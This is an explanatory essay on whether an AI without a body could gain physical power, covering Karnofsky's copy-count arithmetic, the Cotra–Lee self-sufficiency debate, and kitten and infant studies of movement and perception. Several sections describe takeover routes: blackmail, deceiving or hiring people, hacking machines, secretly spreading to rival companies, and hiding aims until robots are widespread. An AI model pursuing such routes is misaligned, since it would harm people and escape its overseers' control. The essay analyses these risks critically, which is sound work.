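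Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think a superintelligence could get that help by paying people, blackmailing them, tricking them or simply asking. It could also take over robots by hacking, or it might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. They compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. Those bosses show that a person can cause violence without being there, but most had built their organisations before they were arrested, and their followers knew that disobedience could get them hurt. An AI with no followers would have to recruit its first ones by other means.

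Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the belief that AIs are stuck inside computers to a failure of imagination. A sceptic may find this frustrating, since no one can refute a plan that hasn't been described. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that a beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can safely predict the result. This reply is weaker outside chess. Chess players see the whole board and start with equal pieces, whereas an AI in a data centre would know less about its surroundings, and its opponents would start with nearly all the resources.

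### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky wanted an argument that didn't depend on superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumed an AI that could do anything a person working remotely from a computer could do, and no more. He expected training such a system to take far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once developers had trained it, they could use the same computing power to run an enormous number of copies.

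Karnofsky's estimate is in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations such as multiplying two numbers. He based his figures on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computation it would take to train and run an AI that could transform the world.

1. Training the AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second.
3. Dividing the training figure by the running figure gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work by one copy.
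4. A year has about 3.15 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so this comes to roughly 317 million years.

The computing power used to train the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is over 100 times the size of the United States armed forces, including reserves. But it is only about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age, so the copies would not rival humanity at first, and Karnofsky's argument depends on their numbers growing. The AIs could earn money to rent more hardware and research ways to run more copies on the same hardware, until there were billions of them. He thought their "virtual economy" could become at least as big as the human one.

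The calculation also leaves out how long the training took. If the developer's chips finished training in three months, the same chips could run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

### What has changed since 2022

Karnofsky's inputs were assumptions about an AI that might arrive around 2036. The training figure was about ten times what Cotra's report projected would be available by then, and the running figure was about a tenth of the report's central estimate. Small changes to either figure make a large difference to the result.

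| Computation for training (FLOP) | Computation per copy (FLOP per second) | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317 million (Karnofsky's inputs) |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | 32 million |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>16</sup> | 3.2 million |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | 317,000 |

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a rough check on the running figure using a real system. It starts from an estimate that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced about 19 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. A person thinks at a speed equivalent to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's output would match that of about 80 million people. But the model often needs many more tokens than a person to do the same job. Based on software tasks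 from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, the output was worth between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into an estimate of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

Epoch AI also put OpenAI's capacity for running models at about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day. Shared among 7 million workers, this is about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP per worker for each second of an eight-hour day, half of Karnofsky's figure. The rough match gives his argument some support, but the interval is so wide that the match could easily be a coincidence. The estimate also covers only tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

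The training figure of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP looks less secure, because a training run that large would take more than 270 years at 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP a day. If human-level AI arrives before developers can afford such a run, it will start with fewer copies, as in the last row of the table. People who expect human-level AI very soon should therefore expect a smaller population at first, unless each copy also needs less compute to run.

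Karnofsky's assumption that running an AI is cheap has also become more doubtful. Developers now improve many answers by having the model reason at length before it replies, which takes more computation for each use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that if each task takes 100 times as much computation, a developer can run only 1% as many copies. The first human-level systems might even cost more than human workers, in which case they couldn't pay for their own expansion. Karnofsky also considers a case in which people create only a few human-level AIs. In that case, a single AI could break into some servers, make a few copies of itself and earn the money to rent more, but high running costs would make this harder.

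Other developments support Karnofsky's argument. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times. Agents also depend on memory and on communication between chips, so a calculation based on FLOP alone could be too high or too low. But in November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That is one organisation's test, but Karnofsky's calculation counts copies of an AI that can do everything a remote worker can, which these models could not.

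### Skilled people on another planet

Karnofsky asks readers who find it hard to fear software to imagine a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about such people, and therefore about a large population of AIs without bodies.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that an attacker has to be present. Criminals already defraud people in countries they have never visited. People on another planet could also become very rich by working for us. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all remote work would double the economy in the most conservative scenario, and multiply it more than tenfold in a scenario its author considers more likely. If people on another planet did that much of our work, we would find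 it very hard to cut them off.

The analogy with people on another planet breaks down because those people would have their own farms, power stations and factories beyond our reach, whereas AIs run on chips in buildings that people own. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find some way to be safe from shutdown. The people on the other planet would also have grown up with bodies, as the woman at the desk did, so they are not evidence for or against the learning claim.

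In other respects the comparison makes AIs look less dangerous than they might be. Governments would treat a hostile planet as a foreign power and watch its messages closely, but AIs work inside companies, often with passwords and permission to change software. A new copy of an AI is also ready to work immediately, while a child takes about twenty years to grow up.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies. It has no body, but it can give people instructions, order materials and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer. Amodei thinks a national security adviser would be very alarmed if a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appeared.

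The word "country" suggests land, farms and an army, which a data centre doesn't have. Amodei calls the lack of a body the best possible counterargument to his view. He answers that the AIs could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and could speed up robotics research or build their own robots. He also doubts they would need a physical presence at all, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met.

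People who work for strangers usually rely on contracts, banks and courts. Those institutions can call on police officers, who have bodies. An AI could use the same institutions as long as it seemed to be a legitimate customer or employer. If the authorities came to see it as an enemy, they could freeze its accounts and tell its workers to stop.

### From the network to the physical world

These authors name four main routes by which an AI without a body could have physical effects.

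1. Money. AIs could earn it by trading, research or ordinary remote work, then use it to rent servers, buy property and pay people. Karnofsky notes that customers generally don't have to show up in person to rent a server.
2. People whom the AI hires, tricks, threatens or persuades. Some might even help knowingly, if the AI promised to treat them well after it took power. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, add that AIs could offer advanced weapons to weaker countries in return for protection.
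3. Machines that are already connected to a network, including cars, drones, factory equipment and laboratory instruments. An AI might break into them, or it might already be operating them as part of its job.
4. Robots and weapons that people hand over. Karnofsky expects companies and armies to put AIs in charge of many machines because it pays. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the longer AIs take to become smart, the more robots there will be for them to control.

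An AI with money can hire people to connect more machines. How many people would take the work depends on the labour market.

Handing over robots is a case of passive loss of control, in which the AI doesn't have to outwit anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the AIs might not begin to behave in unintended ways until years or decades later. But an AI that runs a fleet of robots has more than network access, so a sceptic could accept this scenario and conclude that people should keep AIs away from robots and weapons. The case that network access alone is enough has to rely on money, on people, and on machines that the AI can reach without permission.

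### Would ordinary technology be enough?

*Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023) argues that an AI could take over without the exotic inventions found in some accounts, such as microscopic machines that hired workers assemble without knowing what they are making. The title contrasts the AI that fights humanity in the *Terminator* films with Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged an Iranian nuclear site while technicians there saw false readings. In this view, improved versions of familiar weapons would be enough if the AI was a good enough strategist. Spanish invaders defeated the Aztecs with ordinary sieges, helped by steel, gunpowder and resistance to disease. Humans have killed about 80% of chimpanzees in a century, mostly unintentionally.

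The scenario begins with an AI that advises the company that built it. The AI secretly spreads to rival companies, then gives them all a steady supply of profitable inventions. One company builds useful robots, and over several years they take over work in factories and armies. The AI waits until then to turn on people because "the hard part" is automating the economy, and without that automation it would inherit a world that no longer functions.

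This makes the takeover less mysterious but doesn't show that an AI could complete it without bodies, because the AI controls robots all over the world by the time it attacks. The historical examples have the same limitation, since both the invaders of Mexico and the people who cut down forests were physically there. The scenario also starts with an AI that is vastly more intelligent than people, so it provides little evidence about Karnofsky's human-level workers. A commenter on the page objected that every version of the story depends on factories, drones or laboratories, so people could protect themselves by keeping control of those. An AI with only network access would have to get past that defence by deceiving people, or by being so useful that they gave up control willingly.

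### Premises that a critic can deny

Both arguments concern what AIs could do if they tried. Karnofsky says so openly and leaves their motives for later essays. A critic who accepts his arithmetic can still deny that the AIs would have hostile aims, that they would work together, or that intelligence turns readily into physical power.

The usual argument that an AI could develop hostile aims is that money, computing power and influence help with almost any goal, so an AI with a goal of its own might seek power even if that goal is harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues call the premises plausible but not certain. Amodei is more doubtful. He thinks people who make this argument wrongly assume that an AI pursues a single narrow goal, whereas real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from. He still takes the danger seriously, because some of those motives could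 be destructive and because models have already behaved in ways their developers didn't intend.

One objection, which the philosopher Bales (2024) reports in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, is that a system can have goals only if it "gives a damn" about something, which requires a body and a place in a social world. An AI without a body would then have no goals, hostile or otherwise. Bales doubts that this settles the matter, because an AI may be goal-driven in the relevant sense without caring about anything. A chess program, for example, steers towards checkmate although it presumably doesn't mind losing. A human attacker could also supply the hostile goal, but the danger would then still involve someone with a body.

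Karnofsky's argument depends more on cooperation among AIs than Bostrom's does, because 300 million human-level AIs with conflicting loyalties would not all fight on the same side. He suggests that they could coordinate by opening email accounts and writing to one another, but this doesn't explain why they would trust one another. Bales thinks cooperation would depend partly on whether people had something to offer the AIs, and on whether AIs could make agreements more easily with one another than with people. Copies of one model might agree easily because they had the same training. But they would have to keep the plan secret from their owners, and a single copy could expose the others by reporting it.

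*Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis's objection to Bostrom's argument that slightly better brains gave humans their dominance over other animals. Davis replied that brains had grown much more before humans appeared, without any such effect. He asked whether an AI might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse. An elephant is presumably much cleverer than a mouse, as well as stronger, but it can't make mice do what it wants.

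Several commenters on the same page traced human power to culture rather than to individual intelligence. People 20,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no writing, metal or engines. AIs would have an advantage over early humans, because they begin with a large part of humanity's written knowledge and can share what they learn. They wouldn't begin with the mines, factories and roads people have built since then.

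Even a wealthy AI might not be able to get the physical resources and staff it needed. One reader worried about an AI that traded shares well enough to collect much of the world's money. Another replied that governments would close the electronic markets and make traders appear in person. People would probably react much more slowly if the profits seemed to belong to an ordinary investment firm. The disagreement is about whether an AI could use its money to acquire land, machinery and loyal staff before anybody realised that it controlled them.

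Bales uses "disenfranchisement" to mean humanity losing its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AIs to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is still speculative. He guesses that AIs won't seek power without limit, partly because people will act to reduce the risk.

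## The case that an AI without hands stays dependent on people

Other critics accept, at least for the sake of argument, that an AI could become cleverer than any human, but deny that this would give it much power. Discovering things, building things and keeping machines running all take physical work. An AI without a body would need people to do that work, and they could refuse.

### Thinking and experimenting

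Kevin Kelly coined the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. His essay *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008) criticises a scenario in which a new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, works out how to design proteins a few hours later, and emails orders to a dozen laboratories. In the scenario, a courier delivers the proteins two days later, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a tiny machine that can build better machines.

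Kelly replied that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain the answer. Somebody has to do experiments, and an experiment on a living thing takes days, months or years, however fast the experimenter thinks. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles.

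Faster thinking shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If thinking takes a fraction *p* of the project's time, and an AI thinks *s* times as fast as people, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, an AI that thinks 100 times as fast finishes only about twice as fast. Even if thinking takes 90% of the time, infinitely fast thought would make the project at most ten times as fast.

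The formula assumes that the AI needs as many experiments as people would and runs them at the same pace. A more intelligent AI might choose more informative experiments or run hundreds at once. Kelly expects AI to speed up science, and in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium, he calls intelligence one factor in progress. His argument works well against a takeover in two days but doesn't rule out one that takes ten years, so it doesn't fully support his advice that readers "can relax."

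One element of the scenario has partly come true. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shapes of many proteins, which can take months to work out in a laboratory. But it learned from shapes that scientists had measured in many experiments over decades.

Constantin, in *Rethinking AI*, bets that no version of AlphaFold will replace laboratory work. She predicts that every drug entering clinical trials will still have been tested in vitro, meaning on cells or molecules outside a living body, before it was tested on animals. In her view, an AI has to interact with the physical world to master it, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for it to invent things that work the first time. Her argument is about models trained only on public or purchased data. An AI that orders experiments from a laboratory and reads the results is interacting with the physical world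 through the people who run them, so her argument supports the claim that an AI needs experiments more than the claim that it needs a body.

Constantin has changed her mind about much else. In 2023 she doubted that AI companies were on course to build minds as intelligent as ours, but she now expects them to do it eventually. She had also assumed that nobody would invest heavily in AI-trained robots, because conventionally programmed ones were cheaper. Then the robot maker Figure AI raised $675 million and another company, Skild, reportedly raised almost $300 million. She concluded that high cost doesn't permanently block a technology that promises enough profit.

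The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, granted in a discussion with readers that a million AIs thinking at 100 times human speed could design a rocket much faster than a human team, but he said somebody would still have to build and test it. He rejected the suggestion that simulations could replace the tests given enough computing power, because every simulation leaves things out and only a physical test can show whether the omissions matter. A supplier might also send a part that doesn't match its specifications. A reader objected that engineers simulate skyscrapers and get them right the first time, without having to watch prototypes collapse.

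Engineers can trust their calculations for a skyscraper because earlier engineers loaded beams until they broke and published the results. An AI can use those results too, so it needs fewer experiments the closer it stays to known technology. A cure for ageing would take many new experiments, but an attack with existing weapons might take very few. The objection to "thinkism", the belief that intelligence can replace experiments, is therefore a better reason to doubt sudden breakthroughs than to doubt serious damage.

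### Why an army is hard to buy

Lee has argued for more than a decade that machines will keep depending on people. Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* (2014) summarises an article he wrote for the news site Vox, in which he said machines need people for energy, raw materials and repairs. Robots could in theory supply all three. But robots able to build and fix all the world's machines would be extremely complex and would need still more robots to service them, which Lee called an infinite regress. He thought evolution had avoided this by starting from the cell, which is fairly simple and copies itself.

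The regress ends if robots can repair one another, as doctors can treat other doctors. Suppose each hour of a robot's work causes wear that takes *r* hours of robot labour to repair, including making spare parts. Repairs cause wear too, so each useful hour takes 1 + *r* + *r*<sup>2</sup> + … hours in total, which adds up to 1 / (1 − *r*) if *r* is less than 1. At *r* = 0.2, the robots need only a quarter more labour than they would if nothing ever broke. If *r* is 1 or more, they can't keep up with their own breakdowns. Whether Lee's objection holds therefore depends on how reliable robots are and how much work it takes to fix them.

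He also argued in 2014 that nobody has written down most of the information needed to solve hard problems. He gave the example of an English speaker who could never become fluent in Chinese from books alone, which resembles Harnad's Chinese dictionary. Language models have since weakened that example by learning to write fluent Chinese mainly from text. The argument is still convincing where the missing information is tacit knowledge of a machine or a material.

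In a discussion of his 2023 essay on Understanding AI, Lee considered Karnofsky's idea that AIs could develop enough military equipment to defeat humanity. He supposed the AIs had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers, and asked what they would do next. Almost every developed country requires a permit for a large factory, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and hear what the factory was for. Recruits with the right skills would work out that they were building killer robots, and some would tell the government. On a deserted Pacific island, the AIs would have to build ports and airports first, and the deliveries would attract attention. Small secret workshops could produce rifles but not the heavy equipment needed for a world war.

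Lee admits that a superintelligence might think of something he hasn't. His list also assumes that the AIs build their own army from nothing. They would need far less secrecy if governments ordered the robots and then put AIs in charge of them. Lee agrees that people could well be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything, and he proposes keeping it away from weapons and essential infrastructure. One reader replied that this would mean giving up much of the economic benefit of AI and robots.

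Lee's 2024 essay in Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, makes a related point using the British codebreakers of the Second World War. In the film *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing and about six colleagues design, build and run a codebreaking machine. In reality, thousands of people worked at Bletchley Park, hundreds built the machines in several factories, and by the end of the war hundreds of women were operating dozens of them. Copies of an AI could now do the work of the mathematicians and clerks, but they couldn't assemble the machines or change a worn part. The project would need far fewer people, but it would still need some.

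Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that the limits on AI's power lie mainly in society. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues against treating AI as a separate species that people must contain. A later guide on their site of the same name restates the thesis that a long chain of causes lies between a more capable AI and its effects on society, and that both benefits and risks appear when people deploy the system, not when developers create it. Companies, institutions and governments can therefore intervene at many points. The guide applies this reasoning even to an AI that improves itself.

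The argument depends on people using those points of control. Lee thinks they can do so without losing much efficiency, just as a passenger can choose a self-driving car's destination and leave the steering to the software. A reader of his 2024 essay objected that a company or army that let AI make the large decisions too would beat one that waited for human approval. If the reader is right, competition will remove many of the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, even if the AI has no body.

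### The work behind one data centre

Cotra, who works at METR, calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. The definition covers the AI systems together with their chips, the industries that make and power those chips, and the robots that build and maintain everything. An AI that could run a power station doesn't qualify if people never connected it to one, unless it found some other way to keep going.

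A single data centre depends on a lot of human labour. Suppose that everyone who works for it, directly or indirectly, stopped on the same day.

1. Electricity would probably fail first. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, and storms bring down lines. A data centre's backup generators run only until their fuel runs out.
2. Then its own equipment would wear out. Pumps, fans and servers break, and a server with a failed part stays broken until somebody replaces it. In his 2023 essay on Understanding AI, Lee wrote that few if any robots could fix overhead power lines or underground cables, or replace failing servers.
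3. The chips would last longer, but the AIs would eventually need new ones. Those come from factories where lithography machines etch tiny patterns onto thin discs of silicon, and the machines need parts and servicing too.
4. The factories would use up their materials. Cotra follows the chain back to mines that supply high-purity quartz for making silicon.

To grow, the AIs would also have to put up new buildings and power stations. At first they could run more copies on the chips they had by making their software more efficient, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. Over centuries they would have to find new materials and sources of energy, cope with their own pollution, and protect themselves against dangers such as magnetic storms.

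The number of workers an AI needs therefore depends on how long it has to last. A few technicians with a store of fuel and spare parts might keep one data centre running for months. Running it for fifty years takes mines, chip factories and a transport system, along with the industries that supply them.

### When Cotra and Lee expect self-sufficient AI

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra thinks it more likely than not that a self-sufficient AI population will exist within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. These forecasts are judgements rather than model results, and they rest largely on what each of them expects from robots.

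Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra suspects that their AI limits them more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make existing robots much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. The human hand has many touch sensors and moves very precisely, and picking something up without crushing it takes the right force. Dancing looks harder than this but is easier for a robot. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers don't yet have the sensors to record what a human hand feels. Others reply that robots could use different sensors, just as many self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lasers and radar.

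Lee himself thinks that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could do most tasks if people redesigned the world's machines with, for example, bigger knobs. Robots then wouldn't have to match the human hand, but somebody would have to change the machines first.

*Repairs.* Lee describes a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and break down after a few days, whereas a human body can work for decades. If an elbow motor wears out every week and the robot has to go back to the factory, nobody will buy it. Lee gives the example of Starship, whose delivery robots carry lunches along pavements at four miles an hour. When he visited the company six years before the debate, the robots already worked well, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs,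 maintenance staff and thin profits held them back.

Cotra says that manufacturers are making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and she uses 10,000 a year as an example. If output started there and doubled every year, and no robots wore out, the total would pass 10 million in the tenth year, 100 million in the fourteenth and a billion in the seventeenth. Lee expects a similar pace, with 10 to 20 years between a good prototype and 100 million or a billion robots. They disagree about whether this growth has begun. Cotra is inclined to count today's robots as the start of the trend, while Lee is waiting for one that can do what a person does and keep working.

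He also thinks it is hard to predict when such a robot will arrive. Ten years ago, the self-driving car company Waymo had software that handled 99% of situations correctly, and it proved very hard to forecast when it would reach 99.99%. Repairs could also change the production figures. Ten million robots would need a million replacements a year if each lasted ten years, but about 520 million replacements or major repairs a year if each lasted a week.

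Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra gives two reasons why this might not stop AIs. Companies could train AI systems to do that work, because automating it would be profitable. Or the AIs might become so good at learning that they could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

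Lee wasn't sure automation would pay. The factories have probably automated most routine tasks already, he said, and the remaining workers are there partly because machines break down at night. Collier and Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC, the largest maker of advanced chips, can supply. A shortage of trained people also holds back new plants in the United States. Lee agreed that more factories would be very profitable and companies would try to automate the work.

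Cotra's two replies cover slightly different cases. Training works only while there are still experts to copy, so it favours an AI that waits. Learning by trial and error could work without them, but physical trials take time, as Kelly would point out, and mistakes in a chip factory are expensive. The profit motive is also weaker for the thousands of less valuable products further up the supply chain, such as valves and lubricants. Collier raised this problem, and Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would do most of the remaining jobs. If such robots don't arrive, her forecast loses much of its support.

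Cotra thinks AI could become self-sufficient without humanoid robots. A superintelligence in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it might need a different kind of technology that would take decades to develop. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some respects, but engineers can't yet build anything that lands on a branch and has a bird's energy efficiency. A finger that heals after a cut may be equally hard to copy. Self-copying biological machines would answer Lee's objection about repairs, since living things repair themselves. But this route also needs more new experimental science than any other, so it is the most exposed to the thinkism objection, which holds that intelligence can't replace experiments.

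Cotra and Lee mostly agree on what to watch. Cotra wants to track the quality of robot hands, the number of humanoid robots, and how much of the work of making chips and electricity still needs people. Lee would add cost and ease of repair. He pays particular attention to humanoids because he expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person. If robotics advanced rapidly but humanoids stayed rare, he would take that as a sign that people remain essential.

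### How many people an AI would need

Complete self-sufficiency is a late milestone, and Cotra thinks weaker ones will matter more for policy. She would like to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people, and Lee didn't dispute this. Nobody has done a proper count, and the answer depends on how much indirect support is included. The count should include the technicians at a chip factory and, less obviously, the people who grow their food.

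An openly hostile AI would find it very hard to force tens of millions of people in dozens of countries to work for it. Once it needs only thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small group of coerced people or willing helpers becomes very important. An AI could guard a few hundred people, or find that many who sincerely wanted it to win.

Cotra suggested that an AI civilisation might eventually need only thousands of people, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more. If machines did 99% of the work of ten million people, the remaining 1% would amount to 100,000 full-time jobs, but doing it would take more than 100,000 people because the work is spread over the whole world. When a machine in a Chilean mine gets stuck, somebody has to be at that mine to fix it. The number of people needed therefore depends on how many places need someone on hand, as well as on how much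 work is left. Lee wasn't sure whether the total would be in the millions, the tens of millions or the hundreds of millions.

This is good evidence that an AI wouldn't survive an open war with humanity any time soon, but weaker evidence that we are safe from an AI that hides its aims. The tens of millions of people who keep today's AI systems running drive trucks, repair power lines and run mines because someone pays them, and most have no reason to think about AI. An AI that hid its aims wouldn't need their loyalty as long as they kept going to work.

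### Extinction and control

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation known for its work on national security. The researchers examined nuclear war, pathogens and malicious geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to do harm). They judged that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but that it could still cause considerable devastation if somebody programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

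*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article by a RAND scientist, states in its subtitle that extinction "wouldn't be that easy". But having a robot body is not one of the three conditions. An AI can get access and authority from the people who install it, so someone who accepts RAND's doubts about extinction can still expect an AI that acts only through networks to cause a disaster.

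Cotra points out that AIs would destroy themselves if they killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient, so an AI that wants to survive has a strong reason to wait. That wouldn't restrain an AI that wrongly believed it could survive without people.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the AI could take control first. It could then take its time, ordering some people to kill others or having a few people make weapons under a false pretext. This would work only if the AI kept control. It would still depend on its subjects for power and repairs, and many human rulers have fallen when their soldiers and workers stopped obeying. But if the AI stayed in power for thirty years, it could make its subjects build robots to replace them.

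In his debate with Cotra, Lee said that a single AI model could in theory run a whole society a decade or more before robots could replace human workers cheaply. The AI would make all the high-level decisions, and people with cameras and earpieces would do exactly as it told them. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with this. They would have a better chance of refusing if they knew the instructions came from an AI and could stop work without cutting off their own electricity and food.

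## What people and animals with limited movement or sight learn about space

Researchers can't test the learning claim on a child without a body, but they have compared kittens that walked around with kittens that were carried. They have also studied toddlers whose muscles are too weak for crawling, adults born without arms, and people blind from birth. If some knowledge comes only from moving or seeing in a certain way, people and animals that have never done so should lack it.

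### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein reared kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day over eight weeks. One kitten in each pair walked freely, and the apparatus pulled the other along so that it saw much the same things. The researchers then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a transparent tabletop with a visible surface just beneath one side and far below the other. As Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo recount in *Rediscovering Richard Held* (2020), the kittens that had walked could tell the shallow side from the apparent drop, but those that had ridden showed no sign of doing so.

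Held's team checked whether riding had simply made the kittens reluctant to move in response to what they saw. They let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kittens later passed the tests with the walking eye and failed with the riding eye, so a general reluctance to move can't explain the failures. In another experiment, kittens that had ridden got the chance to walk. They needed more hours than kittens that had always walked to learn to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface.

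Other researchers found the original result hard to repeat. One team suspected that the kittens that rode had been bored, so it gave some riders toy cars to watch and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads, which closed a switch. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, report that these kittens responded correctly at the cliff although they hadn't been able to walk. The team concluded that attention mattered more than walking. But the kittens could still move their heads and eyes, so they may have learned from how the view changed when they did. The experiment suggests that kittens can learn about depth without walking, but it doesn't show what a kitten would learn if it couldn't move at all.

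Froese and Ortiz-Garin also mention an objection to judging what an animal sees from what it does. The riders in the original experiment may have seen the drop clearly but had no chance to connect it with their leg movements. If so, walking taught the other kittens how to use what they saw.

More recent work uses mice and virtual reality. Attinger (2017), in *Visuomotor coupling shapes a sensorimotor circuit in mouse Cortex*, found that part of the brain's visual system develops normally only if what a mouse sees is linked to how it moves. As Froese and Ortiz-Garin describe the experiment, one mouse walked on a large ball and changed the view on its screen, while a second mouse received the same view and the same rotation of its ball. The second mouse could still move its legs differently, so its movements had no regular relation to what it saw. It may have developed poorly because it had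 no control over what it saw or because its experience was so irregular. The effect was at least partly reversible, since Widmer et al. (2022) report that a brain response missing in mice raised this way appears after they first experience a normal link between movement and sight.

Experiments on people have also had mixed results. Held asked volunteers to mark the corners of a square while they looked at their hand through a prism that shifted everything sideways. The volunteers learned to correct for the shift when they moved the hand themselves, but not when an experimenter moved it for them. Several later studies found no such difference, and some found that people could adapt without moving at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, most researchers eventually agreed that moving oneself helps but isn't essential.

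Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to isolate the effect of controlling the movement more strictly. They blindfolded 35 pairs of adults and gave each person a device that turns the distance to an object into vibration. Both devices were on the same bar, so when one person moved theirs, the partner's hand moved the same way and felt the same vibrations. Each person then said which of two objects was wider. The researchers found no evidence that choosing the movement gave people an advantage. However, several participants said they used strategies that didn't rely on perceiving space, and all of them had been moving about for some twenty years before the experiment.

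### Crawling and the fear of heights

Babies who have just started to crawl will plunge off a bed or down a staircase if nobody stops them. Two to four weeks later they avoid the edge. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reports that mothers describe this change very consistently and that laboratory tests confirm it. When an experimenter lowers babies towards the deep side of a visual cliff, their hearts slow down if they don't yet avoid edges and speed up if they do.

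Babies can see the drop before they can crawl, but they aren't yet afraid of it. Six-month-olds who can't crawl stretch out their arms when an adult lowers them towards the shallow side, but not when the adult lowers them towards the deep side. Falls don't seem to explain the later fear either, since babies who have fallen more often are little or no more cautious.

Anderson and colleagues favour an explanation based on balance. We sense our own movement partly from the way the scene flows past our eyes, which is why passengers in a stationary train can feel that they are moving when the next train pulls out. On this account, babies come to rely on that flow as they crawl, so they feel unsteady when they look over an edge. A few babies become wary of edges before they can crawl, so crawling can't be the only way to acquire the fear.

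Crawling is also linked to finding hidden objects. In a classic test, a baby finds a toy several times in one place, then watches an adult hide it in another. Young babies usually look in the old place. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reviews a study in which babies of eight and a half months did better if they could crawl or had used a baby-walker, a wheeled frame that lets a baby move around before it can walk. In another study, babies with less than four weeks' experience of moving around did no better than those with none.

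The baby-walker result makes it less likely that crawlers do better only because their brains and muscles mature early, but it doesn't rule this out, because parents may be more likely to put a lively baby in a walker. Not every advantage lasts, either. Oudgenoeg-Paz's group found that Dutch children who walked earlier used more advanced spatial language at 32 months. But the age at which children reached milestones like walking did not predict their spatial memory at four or six, while how much they explored did.

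Anderson and colleagues distinguish experiences that induce a skill, meaning the skill would never appear without them, from experiences that only speed up its development or maintain it. The studies of crawling are consistent with crawling either inducing the skill or speeding it up. To find out whether the skill would appear anyway, researchers have to study children who never crawl.

### Children who have never crawled or walked

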